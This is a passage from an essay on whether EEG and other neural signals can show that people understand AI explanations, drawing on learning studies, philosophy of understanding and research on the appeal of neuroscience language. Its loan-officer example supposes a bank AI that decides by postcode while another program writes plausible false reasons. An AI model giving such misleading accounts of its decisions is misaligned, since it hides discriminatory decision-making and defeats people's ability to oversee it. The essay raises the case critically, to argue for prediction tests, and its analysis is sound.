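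The individual results also raise doubts about the workload estimates. One learner in the EEG group solved 89% of the exercises correctly, but the system never raised the difficulty above 3.2, while most of the group reached 6.6. This learner got none of the test questions right before or after the training. Another learner solved only 10% of the exercises, yet the difficulty rose to 6.6, and this learner still improved by eight points. In the control group, everyone solved between 57% and 68% of the exercises.

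One reason may be that very hard exercises had produced EEG patterns similar to those from very easy ones, probably because people stopped trying. Walter and colleagues left the hardest exercises out when they trained the model, but learners could still give up later. If a learner gives up and the estimated workload falls, the system gives them harder exercises.

The researchers could not check the workload estimates during the training, because an exercise that was demanding at the start could be easy half an hour later. They judged the system by how much people learned, which is a sensible way to evaluate a teaching aid and would suit explanations too. A system that rephrased an explanation whenever an EEG signal suggested confusion would be useful if people then accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, whatever the signal measured. But this result would not show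 that the signal measured comprehension, since a second explanation might help people regardless of when it appeared. To test the signal, researchers could give a control group the same number of extra explanations at random times.

### Two readers in the same brain state

Even a perfect measure of what happens in a reader's brain could not show whether the reader understands the AI model. Suppose two loan officers at different banks, Ana and Ben, read the same explanation: "The application was refused because monthly repayments exceed 40% of income." Afterwards, their brains are in exactly the same state. Both know what the sentence means, and both expect the AI to refuse the next applicant whose repayments are above 40%.

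At Ana's bank, the AI follows the rule given in the explanation. At Ben's bank, it decides mainly by postcode, and a separate program writes plausible reasons. Both officers have comprehended the explanation, but only Ana understands the model. No brain recording could reveal this difference, because it lies in the banks' AI systems.

Yang and colleagues define understanding an AI as expecting what it actually does. Under this definition, a neural recording provides information only about the expectation. A prediction test compares that expectation with what the AI does, and Ben would soon start to fail it.

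Ben's brain state will differ from Ana's once he notices his wrong predictions, but only because he has seen the AI's behaviour. Until then, the recordings are the same. A better approach is to use a neural signal to check whether the reader has comprehended the explanation, and technical tests to check whether the explanation is true of the model. This would be enough if both checks were reliable, but even a perfect neural measure of comprehension would not show that Ben's explanation is false.

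The physics and programming studies largely avoid this difficulty because the facts are settled and experts know them. Meshulam and colleagues point out that students who share a misunderstanding would have similar brain patterns, but experts would not share that misunderstanding. For a large AI model, there may be no experts who understand it well enough to serve as a standard for comparison. If most users of a system believed the same false explanation, high alignment between their brains would indicate a shared mistake.

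### Abilities, facts and feelings

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and their accounts call for different tests. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Someone can have an ability without using it, as a sleeping chess player still knows how to play. A recording made while a person reads might therefore miss the ability. One made while they apply the explanation to a new case would be more informative, but the researcher could then also see whether they get the case right.

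Other philosophers place more weight on grasping facts and how they fit together. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that understanding a subject requires the central beliefs about it to be true. By this standard, Ben doesn't understand his bank's AI, however skilfully he reasons from the explanation. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), argues that useful simplifications can provide understanding even if they are not strictly true, as when scientists learn about real gases from equations for ideal ones. This matters for AI because almost every explanation simplifies the model. On Elgin's account, a rule that leaves out an exception for home owners might provide some understanding, but an invented rule that hides the use of postcodes would not.

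A neural signal may be more likely to track the sense of understanding than understanding itself. J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, partly because people are overconfident. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues found a similar effect for AI. People without technical training felt they understood a model from explanations of individual decisions, but became less sure once the researchers examined their understanding.

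A classifier trained on people's ratings of their own understanding will at best learn to detect the feeling of understanding. Training it on a comprehension test is better but may not be enough, because people who understand usually also feel that they do. The most informative comparison is between two groups who feel equally sure that they have understood, only one of which can predict the AI's answers. The other group matters most for preventing overreliance because, unlike people who know they are confused, its members have no reason to ask for help or ignore the explanation.

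### The appeal of brain evidence

People who evaluate claims about neural measures may be too easily satisfied. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others only restated the finding. Half included a remark about the brain that added nothing to the logic. People without training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying with the remark. Experts did not share this preference.

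A related claim about brain images has replicated less well. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported in *Seeing is believing* that articles seemed better reasoned when a brain image accompanied them. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants and found that the image had little or no influence.

The effect of neuroscience language seems more robust. *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) found it again, and found that adding brain images made no further difference. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, found a mild overall effect that varied widely between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and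 when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they had understood than when they judged how convincing something was or reached a verdict as mock jurors.

These experiments used explanations of human psychology, so it is uncertain how much the effect applies to claims about AI systems. A buyer who reads that an explanation "reduces frontal theta" might conclude that people understand it better, although the phrase describes only a change in the EEG. One precaution is to restate the claim without mentioning the brain, for example as "people worked less hard when they saw the explanation." A buyer who reads this version is more likely to ask for a comprehension test, because it leaves open whether people understood the explanation.
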